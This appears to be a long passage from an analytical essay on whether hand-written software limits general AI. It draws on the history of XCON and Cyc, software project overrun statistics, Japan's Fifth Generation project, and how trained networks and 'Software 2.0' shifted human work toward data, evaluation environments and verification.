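Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Before assembly, somebody had to add any missing parts to the order and work out where the 90 or so components went. DEC had tried to automate this with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began working on the problem in December 1978, as he recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981). DEC later called the system he built XCON.

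McDermott built a prototype of R1 with about 250 rules in three months, and it configured simple orders correctly. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules. DEC then tested it on 50 recent orders, and six experts checked the results, spending an hour or more on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. R1 had taken less than one person-year of work to reach this point.

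R1 hardly searched, because it used its rules to build a single acceptable configuration instead of trying several and rejecting the bad ones (McDermott 1980). A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step, so R1 needed enough rules to choose correctly at every one. Faster hardware could do little to improve such a system. An order took about 2.5 minutes of processor time in 1979, and a computer ten times as fast would have produced the same configuration, with the same mistakes, in 15 seconds.

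R1's results in the factories disappointed many people at DEC, who had expected it to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which were not R1's fault: errors in the data people gave it and confusion by the person reporting. That leaves faults in R1's rules or component data on roughly 24 per cent of orders, about the same rate as the 12 mistakes in 50 that the engineers had already corrected. New orders kept exposing new gaps, which McDermott attributed to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

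### From 250 rules to 6,200

R1 kept growing for years after it entered regular use.

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Rules for complex orders |
| June 1980 | about 500 | A rewrite that removed duplicate and unnecessary rules |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and missing knowledge |
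| About 1983 | 2,500 | More types of computer and new options |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Further growth |

At first, new rules were easy to add. In 1980 the factories wanted R1 to handle incomplete orders differently, and customers wanted special layouts. McDermott's team and DEC's engineers added both with almost no change to the existing rules. But McDermott found that adding rules one at a time made the program convoluted and hard to understand. The 1980 rewrite took about four person-months, and he expected that R1 would need another rewrite.

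DEC set up a group of 12 people to run R1. Five maintained the rules, three collected component data, three worked on how the rest of the company used R1, and one managed the group. The rule maintainers needed about three months to learn the rule language. Stephen Polit, who worked at DEC, reported in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the group took about a year to take over maintenance, with much help from Carnegie Mellon. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

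*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. If any rule could affect any other, maintainers would have to consider about 19 million pairs of rules. Dividing the same rules into 62 independent groups of 100 would reduce that to about 300,000.

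DEC therefore designed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. RIME assigned each rule to a step in an explicit procedure, such as proposing actions, rejecting unsuitable ones or carrying out the chosen one. This made it easier for maintainers to tell when a rule would take effect. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so their paper is better evidence that XCON was hard to maintain than that RIME made it easier.

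DEC's changing products caused much of this work, and any program that configured them would have needed updates. The telephone company AT&T had the same problem with its own configuration system, PROSE. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that the rate of change for some AT&T products approached the 40 to 50 per cent a year that DEC had estimated for R1. PROSE stored knowledge as descriptions of products, and its language could detect many contradictions automatically. Its developers found this much easier to maintain than a large collection of rules would have been. Better design can therefore reduce the work of maintaining hand-written knowledge, but people still have to learn about each new product and describe it.

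### Why experts could not simply write down what they knew

People in the field called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". McDermott's experts could explain the ordinary cases, but they remembered many of the exceptions only when R1 made a mistake. When he showed them a configuration, they would object to part of it, and the conversation would bring out several related rules. For two parts of the job, the experts assured him that they had told him everything, so he wrote conventional routines instead of rules. The experts were wrong, and his team replaced the routines with about 25 rules.

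It was hard to judge how much work remained on an expert system. In April 1979 McDermott guessed that the R1 prototype had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later R1 had three times as many rules, and it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. The unfinished part of an expert system consists largely of cases that nobody has thought of yet, so its builders cannot count them.

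McDermott did not expect R1 ever to be complete. He worried that DEC's managers saw it as a program that its makers could finish, when they should have seen it as an expert that would always make some mistakes.

### Brittleness outside the domain

The other problem was brittleness, which Lanier later complained of in ordinary software. An expert system had no general understanding to fall back on when a case differed slightly from those its rules covered. The first version of R1, for example, assumed that every computer room was indefinitely long and laid out the cabinets in a straight line, so it couldn't work out the length of some cables. Even someone who knew nothing about VAX computers would know that a room has limited space, but nobody had written a rule for it. McDermott's team later added about 100 rules for floor layout.

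An obvious remedy for brittleness was to give the system basic principles for working out unfamiliar cases. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called such designs "high-road" systems and reported that they were usually too slow for large practical problems because they worked in very small steps. Most of the expert systems in their middle category relied on ready-made tactics instead. Faster computers could have helped the high-road systems, so brittleness was partly a hardware problem, but people still had to write the principles.

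### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems lacked common sense, and that supplying it would solve both brittleness and the knowledge bottleneck. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write this knowledge down. In *Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1986) argued that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up because they lacked a large base of knowledge about the world. Under their plan, people would have to write that base by hand until it was large enough for Cyc to acquire more by reading.

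The team studied encyclopedia articles mainly to find what the writers assumed every reader already knew. An article on a battle does not explain that dead soldiers stay dead, or that a general cannot be in two places at once. The team wrote this knowledge in a formal language based on logic, so that a program could combine the statements and draw conclusions.

One use of Cyc was to search for photographs by their captions. In *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat gave the example of a user who asks for a picture of a happy person. The caption "a man watching his daughter learn to walk" does not contain the word "happy", but Cyc could find the picture if it had rules that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something.

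Cyc's staff could not keep so many statements consistent. For example, "Vampires do not exist" is true, but a program must assume they do to answer questions about *Dracula*. The staff therefore divided Cyc into contexts they called microtheories. Statements within a microtheory had to agree, but they could contradict statements in another. DEC kept XCON manageable as it grew in much the same way, by limiting which rules could affect each other.

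Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1995 his team had spent about 100 person-years and written about a million statements, four times as many as he had thought necessary. They had worked much faster than he expected, but Cyc was far from complete. Like McDermott, but on a larger scale, Lenat had underestimated how much there was to write.

According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc, the project eventually produced about 30 million statements and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is an average of 15,000 statements per person-year, or one every eight minutes of a 2,000-hour working year. The average makes writing by hand look more productive than it was, because many statements were simple facts and some came from existing databases. Even so, it suggests that slow writing was not the main obstacle.

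Cyc had some paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help medical researchers find suitable patients for studies. But it never learned to read widely and teach itself, and Liu concludes that it failed as a route to general intelligence. Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could show every step of its reasoning, and that language models would be more reliable if they worked with such a system.

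Cyc is stronger evidence than XCON that hand-written knowledge scales badly, because common sense changes much more slowly than a company's products. Cyc's staff were mostly adding new knowledge rather than replacing outdated entries. But Cyc was only one project, and its failure had other possible causes. Formal logic may be a poor way to express common sense, or the program may have needed better ways to find the few relevant statements among millions. Cyc's owner also kept most of it private, so outsiders could not test it thoroughly.

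### Where hand-written rules paid off

XCON was almost certainly a good investment for DEC. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it configured almost every computer DEC sold and saved $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text reports that DEC itself claimed about $40 million a year. These savings are hard to check because nobody knows what DEC would have spent without XCON. But even 100 people working on XCON at $100,000 each would have cost only $10 million a year, well below either figure. DEC also built other configuration systems the same way, and Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) reviewed a decade of that work.

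XCON was not typical, though. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (1987), Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal described their system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever entered operation. XCON had a narrow task, a large number of orders and experts who could see whether an answer was right. McDermott thought it fortunate that he had started with the VAX. DEC's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components, and he believed that DEC would probably never have adopted XCON if he had begun with them.

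Rule systems survive in business software. Oracle, for example, sells a tool in which users write policies as rules, run them on large batches of cases and get reports that explain the decisions. Such tools suit tax or benefit rules particularly well because legislators have already written the rules down, so programmers don't have to extract them from an expert's memory. The reports are also useful because an official may need to explain exactly why the program refused a claim.

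The record therefore supports the software argument against any forecast that assumes people will write general AI rule by rule. R1's builders needed thousands of rules for one company's computers, and Cyc's builders wrote millions without reaching general common sense. Faster hardware would not have shortened either project much. But these projects cannot show that AI has to be written by hand. McDermott blamed R1's convoluted rules partly on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Lenat thought that learning could not go far until people had supplied common sense by hand, but language models later acquired much of it from ordinary text.

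## Do the failure rates of large software projects apply to building general AI?

Large software projects often run late, cost more than planned or get cancelled. If building general AI is a very large software project, we might expect the same of it. This is a reference-class argument, which predicts the outcome of a new case from similar past cases. Its strength depends on how often software projects fail and how closely building general AI resembles them.

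### The CHAOS reports

The best-known failure rates come from the *Chaos Report*, published in 1994 by the Standish Group, an American research firm. The *Chaos Report* classed only 16.2 per cent of software projects as successful, meaning that they finished on time, on budget and with all the planned features. Companies cancelled another 31.1 per cent. The report called the other 52.7 per cent "challenged" because they produced working software that was late, over budget and short of features. Most papers that claim there is a "software crisis" cite this one study, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

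Standish also reported an average cost overrun of 189 per cent, which is probably far too high. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found three surveys from 1984 to 1992 that put the average at 33 or 34 per cent. Standish had described its figure in three inconsistent ways, one of which implied an overrun of 89 per cent. It had also asked executives "to share failure stories", so its sample probably contained too many bad projects. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had chosen the projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free.

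The Dutch computer scientists Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef made a more basic criticism in 2010. Standish compares each project with its own forecast, so its success rate partly measures how well managers forecast. A manager who asks for $2 million to do a $1 million job can easily succeed, while one who asks for $1 million and spends $1.1 million has a project that Standish classes as "challenged", even if the software is identical.

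Standish later changed its definition of success to require a satisfied customer instead of the full list of features. Its *CHAOS Report 2015* found that, by this definition, 29 per cent of projects succeeded in 2015 and 19 per cent failed. Between 2011 and 2015, 61 per cent of small projects succeeded, but only 6 per cent of the largest did. Standish sells a service that breaks large projects into small ones, so it has an interest in this result. *Endless Modernization*, a later Standish paper (Johnson and Mulder 2020), put the success rate of software written from scratch at 26 per cent.

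Independent surveys have found less severe problems. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60 to 80 per cent of projects took more work or time than planned, and that the average overrun was 30 to 40 per cent.

### Why the average overrun means little

A modest average cost overrun can hide a few very large ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared the budgets and actual costs of 1,471 projects, most of them at American public agencies. The average overrun was 27 per cent, but a sixth of the projects overran by an average of 200 per cent. The other five-sixths must therefore have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average.

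Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected a larger sample of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The largest overrun was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

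One project can dominate an average. Suppose that 99 projects out of 100 cost exactly their estimates and one costs 81 times its estimate. The median ratio of cost to estimate is 1.0 and the average is 1.8, as in the study, but no project costs close to 1.8 times its estimate. Without the project that overran, the average would be 1.0. If that project had cost 280 times its estimate, the average would be 3.8.

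Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is about (x/2)^−1.3, so each doubling of x divides that share by about 2.5. This distribution has no finite variance, so a sample's standard deviation doesn't converge as the sample grows. A sample ten times as large should also contain a worst overrun about six times as bad.

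AI forecasts depend more on delays than on cost overruns, and the delays were less extreme. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 projects. The table applies their fitted curves to projects that at least doubled their estimate.

| Multiple of the estimate | Share exceeding it in cost | Share exceeding it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41% | 20% |
| 10 times | 12% | 2.5% |
| 20 times | 5% | 0.5% |

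The true risks are probably higher than these figures. The sample left out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data. Firms that keep good records and are willing to show them may also manage their projects better.

### How one problem spreads

In 2003 the clothing company Levi Strauss had different computer systems in different countries, many of them incompatible. It decided to replace them with a single system, on a budget of less than $5 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that Walmart, a major customer, then required the new system to connect to its supply software. Weak financial controls nearly forced Levi Strauss to restate its results. During the changeover the company could not fill orders and had to close its three American distribution centres for a week. In 2008 it took a charge of $192.5 million for the project.

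The new system cost so much because orders, accounts and warehouses all depended on it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think such dependencies may explain the power law. They simulated a project with 300 components, gave one component an overrun at random and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. Across 5,000 runs, the total overruns roughly followed a power law. But they had linked one component to 75 others and assumed that the overrun did not shrink as it spread. The simulation therefore shows that dependencies can produce this pattern, but not that they did so in the real projects.

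### Is general AI a special case?

Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend reference class forecasting, in which planners start from the results of similar projects instead of the details of their own plan. Britain and Denmark require it for big public projects. It is meant to correct people's habit of thinking that their own project is different. *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector projects, found that projects whose staff called them unique were three times as likely to have extreme overruns. This finding is a reason for caution about claims that the usual failure rates do not apply to AI.

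Even so, the record of large software projects is hard to apply to AI timelines. Overruns are measured against a plan, and nobody has a budget or schedule for general AI. If we treat Kurzweil's 2001 forecast as a plan, it allowed about 29 years for the software. Taking twice as long would move the date from around 2030 to the late 2050s. This supports the conclusion that AI will arrive later than forecast, but not that it will never arrive, since even in Standish's 1994 figures, 69 per cent of projects ended with working software.

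The failure rates of large software projects could also understate the risk of failure for general AI. A company building a payroll system knows that such systems are possible, but developers of general AI may be using a method that cannot work at all. The project statistics contain few cases of this kind.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation project shows that an AI programme can carry out its plan and still disappoint. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to build computers that reasoned from stored knowledge. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports that they planned a prototype with 1,000 processors that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a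 second. The project was meant to take ten years but took eleven, and it cost about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to about $417 million.

The researchers did build machines with about 1,000 processors. Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994) reports that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that one program proved open problems in algebra. But a committee set up by the ministry concluded that the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Between 1991 and 1993 the ministry cut the annual budget from 7.2 billion yen to 1.3 billion. A 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the computer industry had moved in a different direction.

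Ordinary computers had also caught up. The prototype's target worked out to between 100,000 and 1 million inferences a second per processor, and by late 1993 the project's own language ran at 2 million inferences a second on a standard workstation.

Two computer scientists who reviewed Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project in 1992 did not think its engineering had failed. Ehud Shapiro (1992) wrote that the project had reached its technological goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought its economic impact at the time was "probably close to zero", but considered this the wrong test for basic research. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, likewise argue that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal.

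The project finished a year late with roughly the machine it had planned, which would count as only a mild failure in Standish's figures. Its more serious problem was that fast logical inference did not lead to general intelligence, just as Cyc's millions of hand-written statements did not. The project is good evidence that AI developers can meet a hardware target and still lack the right software, but much weaker evidence that overruns will delay general AI.

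The plan may also have made it harder to change methods. According to David Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and the project's fixed milestones and promised machines seem to have prevented changes of direction.

### How training a model differs

Many of the disasters Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe began when new software had to fit existing institutions and systems. The retailer Kmart customised a new system so heavily that maintaining it would have cost too much. The developers of Germany's truck toll system struggled to combine different pieces of software, and by one estimate the government lost more than $10 billion in revenue.

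Developers who train a language model have fewer of these problems. Hardware faults can interrupt their work, but the main target is a single number, the model's error in predicting text, and no customer can change it halfway through. They can also test a plan with much less computation by training smaller models first. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

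In Standish's data, 22 per cent of projects with precise goals succeeded, compared with 38 per cent of those with vague ones. This doesn't show that a precise target is no help, because Standish counts customer satisfaction as part of success, and a vague goal is probably easier to satisfy. A more serious limitation of prediction error as a target is that nobody knows what level of it would amount to general AI, or whether any would. A training run can therefore hit its target exactly and still produce a model that lacks some important ability.

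### When one success is enough

Levi Strauss had one project, so its failure was a disaster for the company. But several laboratories are trying to build general AI, and it will arrive when the first of them succeeds. If five independent attempts each have an 80 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 67 per cent.

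But the attempts may share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the method they all use cannot produce general AI. If it can, each attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of failing. Each attempt still has an 80 per cent chance of failing overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), but the chance of at least one success in n attempts is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), which never exceeds 50 per cent.

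| Attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Chance of a success with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

Competition also makes extreme delays matter less. If each of five teams has an independent one-in-six chance of a disastrous overrun, the chance that all five have one is about 1 in 7,800. A shortage of chips or electricity could still delay them all.

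The Fifth Generation project had a shared cause of this kind. Warren describes research institutes in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe as overseas counterparts with very similar research directions, so they gave little protection against the risk that logic programming was the wrong method. Today's leading laboratories also share a method, since nearly all of them train Transformers on large amounts of text. This method has a much better record than logic programming had, so a shared failure looks less likely, but adding more laboratories of the same kind would do little to reduce that risk.

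### Deploying AI in organisations

The usual failure rates apply much better to organisations that install AI than to laboratories that train it. A hospital that wants a model to manage appointments has to connect it to patient records, satisfy privacy law and change how its staff work. Levi Strauss had the same difficulties, and a more capable model removes only some of them.

Surveys from 2025 suggest that many such projects fail. S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42 per cent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives that year, up from 17 per cent in 2024. MIT's NANDA project reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. That figure deserves the same suspicion as Standish's 189 per cent. It was based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects, and many of the projects had had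 little time to earn a return. The S&P figure is more useful because it measures what companies did, though a company may sensibly abandon several cheap trials to find one that works.

Failed deployments can delay AI's effects on the economy for years after a capable model exists. They could also delay the model itself if customers disappointed by earlier models stopped funding development. But laboratories can use their own models in AI research with much less trouble, because their staff write much of the software the models work with and can change it as needed.

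## What did trained networks replace, and what work did they leave?

Cyc's staff had to write down all the knowledge the program would use. Developers of a trained network skip that step. They write a short program that defines the network, choose a measure of error and supply data. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

### How training sets the weights

Suppose a programmer wants to convert yards to feet but doesn't know how many feet are in a yard. They write the formula feet = w × yards, start with w = 1, and supply one example, that 2 yards is 6 feet. The formula gives 2 feet, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error here is −16, meaning that a small increase in w reduces the error by about 16 times the size of that increase. The optimiser raises w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6, and repeats.

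| Step | w | Answer for 2 yards | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 |

The weight approaches 3, a number that nobody typed in.

Language models learn in the same way with far more weights. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete example in 200 lines of Python that trains a tiny model on a list of 32,000 first names. The program takes a name, and the network gives each of 27 symbols (the letters and a marker for the start or end of a name) a probability of coming next. The error is large when the correct symbol got a low probability. The program then works backwards through the calculation to find how each of the network's 4,192 weights affected the error, and changes them all slightly. After 1,000 names, the typical probability of the correct symbol has risen from 1 in 27 to about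 1 in 11. The model can then invent names such as "kamon" and "karia", although the code contains no rules about English names.

This 200-line program has 21 weights per line of code. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which would be nearly 900 million per line in a program of the same length. Real training systems need far more code, but Karpathy says the rest is for efficiency and leaves the core algorithm unchanged.

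### Software 2.0

Karpathy had made the general argument nine years earlier in *Software 2.0* (2017), when he was head of AI at Tesla. He called code that people write "Software 1.0" and the weights of a network "Software 2.0". The source code of Software 2.0 is the data and the network's design, which training compiles into a working program. If a vision network misses bicycles behind parked vans, its developers add labelled pictures of such bicycles and train it again instead of writing a rule about vans.

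Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, reported in 2017 that 500 lines of neural-network code had replaced about 500,000 lines in Google Translate. In 2016, Google had found that the neural system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than the old one. The line counts exaggerate the saving, because the 500 lines call on TensorFlow, a large library that Google's programmers wrote by hand. The old system was also not entirely hand-written, since it took its phrase translations from statistics.

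People wrote most of what a language model learns from, but they wrote it for other purposes. At 1,000 words an hour, a trillion words would take about 500,000 person-years to write, which is 250 times the labour that went into Cyc. AI developers collected this text with a tiny fraction of the labour of writing it. The premise that people must write the software is therefore much weaker for language models than for expert systems.

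*Software 2.0* predicted that networks would replace hand-written code wherever a program's results were easy to test but the program itself was hard to design. It listed image and speech recognition, translation and Go, and reported early signs of the same change in databases. Where people already know the rules, as in payroll, writing them down is usually easier and more exact than collecting examples to train a network.

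### Brooks's four properties

Brooks blamed the difficulty of software on its complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Training moved most of the complexity into the weights. A network's code repeats nearly uniform operations, mostly multiplying grids of numbers and replacing negative results with zero, much like Brooks's tall building with the same floor repeated many times. The weights are as varied as the parts of any program, but nobody has to write them or keep them all in mind. Brooks counted choosing an algorithm as essential work, so training now does some of what he thought only people could do.

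Trained networks learn from data some of the arbitrary rules that software must conform to, so programmers don't have to write those rules by hand. A translation network, for instance, learns French irregular verbs from examples, even though nobody designed the verbs to a common plan. A network can't learn a tax rate that changed last week this way, because no examples exist yet. Somebody has to give it the new rate or connect it to a program that has it.

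Changeability remains a difficulty, though different changes are now hard. According to *Software 2.0*, developers can remove half of a network's channels, retrain it, and get a network that runs twice as fast and works slightly worse. Trading quality for speed in this way would be hard in a large C++ program. But correcting one behaviour, which might take one line in a written program, can require new examples and more training, which may alter other behaviour.

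Invisibility got worse. Programmers can at least read ordinary code, whereas reading billions of weights tells them almost nothing.

### Results that no hand-written program had reached

The best evidence that trained networks escaped the old limits is what they can do. What language models did in mathematics in 2026 went far beyond anything hand-written programs had achieved, even though those programs had beaten the world chess champion and one, from the Fifth Generation project, had solved open problems in algebra.

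In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. One consequence concerns Max Cut, the problem of dividing people into two groups so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. A standard method always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it.

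In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describes the proof's central construction as completely new and calls it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Another of the results was a method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous best needed about n^2.37.

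On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n never strays much more than √n from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, volunteers certified that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

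Cyc's staff took about four decades to produce 30 million statements. The comparison is rough, since a line of proof is not a fact about the world, but the proof shows that the speed of human writing no longer limits how much exact, formal text a project can produce.

These successes also depended on people and on ordinary software. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites Quanta Magazine's account of Alpöge guiding Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It also built on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, where experts had already stated the hypothesis in Lean and vetted the wording. That vetting mattered because a perfect proof of a wrongly worded statement would have been worthless, as Brooks had warned about specifications.

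Checking the proof took conventional programs too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean and its checkers that year, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. He responded by building a checker with its own proof of correctness, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

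### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described the remaining work at Google before language models became important. It argued that machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They have the ordinary kind of technical debt, which is future maintenance cost created by the way a system was built, plus more that comes from their data.

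Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and the number of bedrooms. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms, so training divides their shared effect on price between two weights. If the company that supplies the data starts counting home offices as bedrooms, the bedroom figures become less informative, and retraining changes the weight on floor area as well. R1's rules affected one another similarly, but its engineers had to find and repair the affected rules themselves, while an optimiser readjusts all the weights automatically. However, R1's program stopped when no rule fitted, while the price model keeps running and gives slightly worse answers, which its owners may not notice for months.

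Data dependencies are also hard to trace. A compiler can list every function that a program calls, but in 2015 few tools could list the data a model relied on or who relied on the model. If a shop's marketing team built a model to score how likely customers are to buy again, the fraud team might start using the scores without telling anyone. When the marketing team improved its model, the fraud team's alarms would change for no reason it could see. Sculley and colleagues called such users "undeclared consumers".

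They also estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5 per cent machine learning code. The rest collects and checks data, runs the model, monitors it and connects it to other programs. They gave the figure as an illustration and did not measure it. Applied to Google Translate, it makes the reduction in code smaller but still large. If the 500 lines were only 5 per cent of the new system, the whole would be 10,000 lines, a fiftieth of the old one.

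The 2015 paper mostly concerns models that a company trains on its own data for one task. A company that rents a language model avoids much of this work but depends on a model that its supplier can change or withdraw. The company must also maintain its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) searched 93,142 Python files from projects that use language models for comments in which programmers admitted to shortcuts. Prompt design was the largest source of debt specific to language models. The study could count only the debt that programmers noticed and wrote down, so the total was probably higher.

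### Work on data and tests

*Software 2.0* predicted that programming teams would split in two. Most people would collect, clean and label data, while a few wrote the training code and the tools the others used. This happened on a large scale. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write and grade training material for AI laboratories, reported paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. This comes to roughly 3,200 person-years a year, more than Cyc used in its whole history.

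Laboratories also pay for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task. An environment has to let the model restart the task many times and score each attempt. A simulated online shop, for example, needs products, a working checkout and a program that checks whether the model bought the right item. People have to design all of this, and if the scoring program has a mistake, the model learns the wrong behaviour. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

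Developers of large models have to prepare even ordinary text. Karpathy notes that they remove duplicates, filter out poor pages and balance the mix of subjects.

Human work remains, but it no longer grows in step with the size of the program. Developers can enlarge a network a thousandfold without writing a thousand times as much code, and they can reuse an environment to train later models. AI also does some of the remaining work, since a second model can often do the grading.

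How far this goes depends on how easily someone can check the results. Karpathy later said that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while trained networks automate what they can verify. An O'Reilly article replied that verification might prove harder than training the models. Mathematics with a proof checker is the most favourable case, because a program can check a million attempts with almost no human effort. Without a checker, even mathematics is less certain. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 October papers came with Lean code. The three that had been retracted by mid-November, over a sign error, were among those without it. A plan for reorganising a hospital has no such checker. Its results may take years to appear, and people will disagree about whether they are good, so training on such tasks still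 needs a lot of slow human judgement.

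## Do trained networks break less easily than written programs?

Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that neural networks and other self-organising methods could grow more complex without becoming brittle. Whether this is true depends on what goes wrong. A network may lose some of its weights, receive an input that someone has changed slightly, or be used in a situation unlike its training data. A network that copes with one of these problems may not cope with the others.

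### Why researchers expected networks to survive damage

In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their PDP research group argued that their networks would resist damage. They were connectionists, who explain thinking by the joint activity of many simple, connected units. Their networks spread each piece of knowledge across many weights, and each weight helped store many pieces. They therefore expected a damaged network to lose performance gradually instead of collapsing, a property called graceful degradation.

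Suppose an artificial neuron adds up 1,000 signals of 0.01 each, for a total of 10, and responds if the total is above 8. If damage removes 50 signals, the total falls to 9.5 and the neuron still responds. It stops only after losing 200 signals. But if a single signal supplied 5 of the 10, losing that signal would stop it.

In a written program, each instruction usually has its own job, and no other instruction can take over. If a programmer types "retrun total" instead of "return total" in a Python file, Python will not run any of the file. Some characters don't matter, such as those in comments for human readers, but a programmer cannot delete a tenth of a program at random and expect it to work.

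Early experiments supported the connectionists. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a small network to produce the meanings of 40 written words, then damaged its connections. The network still got many of the words right, and some of its mistakes were words with related meanings. People with a reading disorder called deep dyslexia make similar mistakes.

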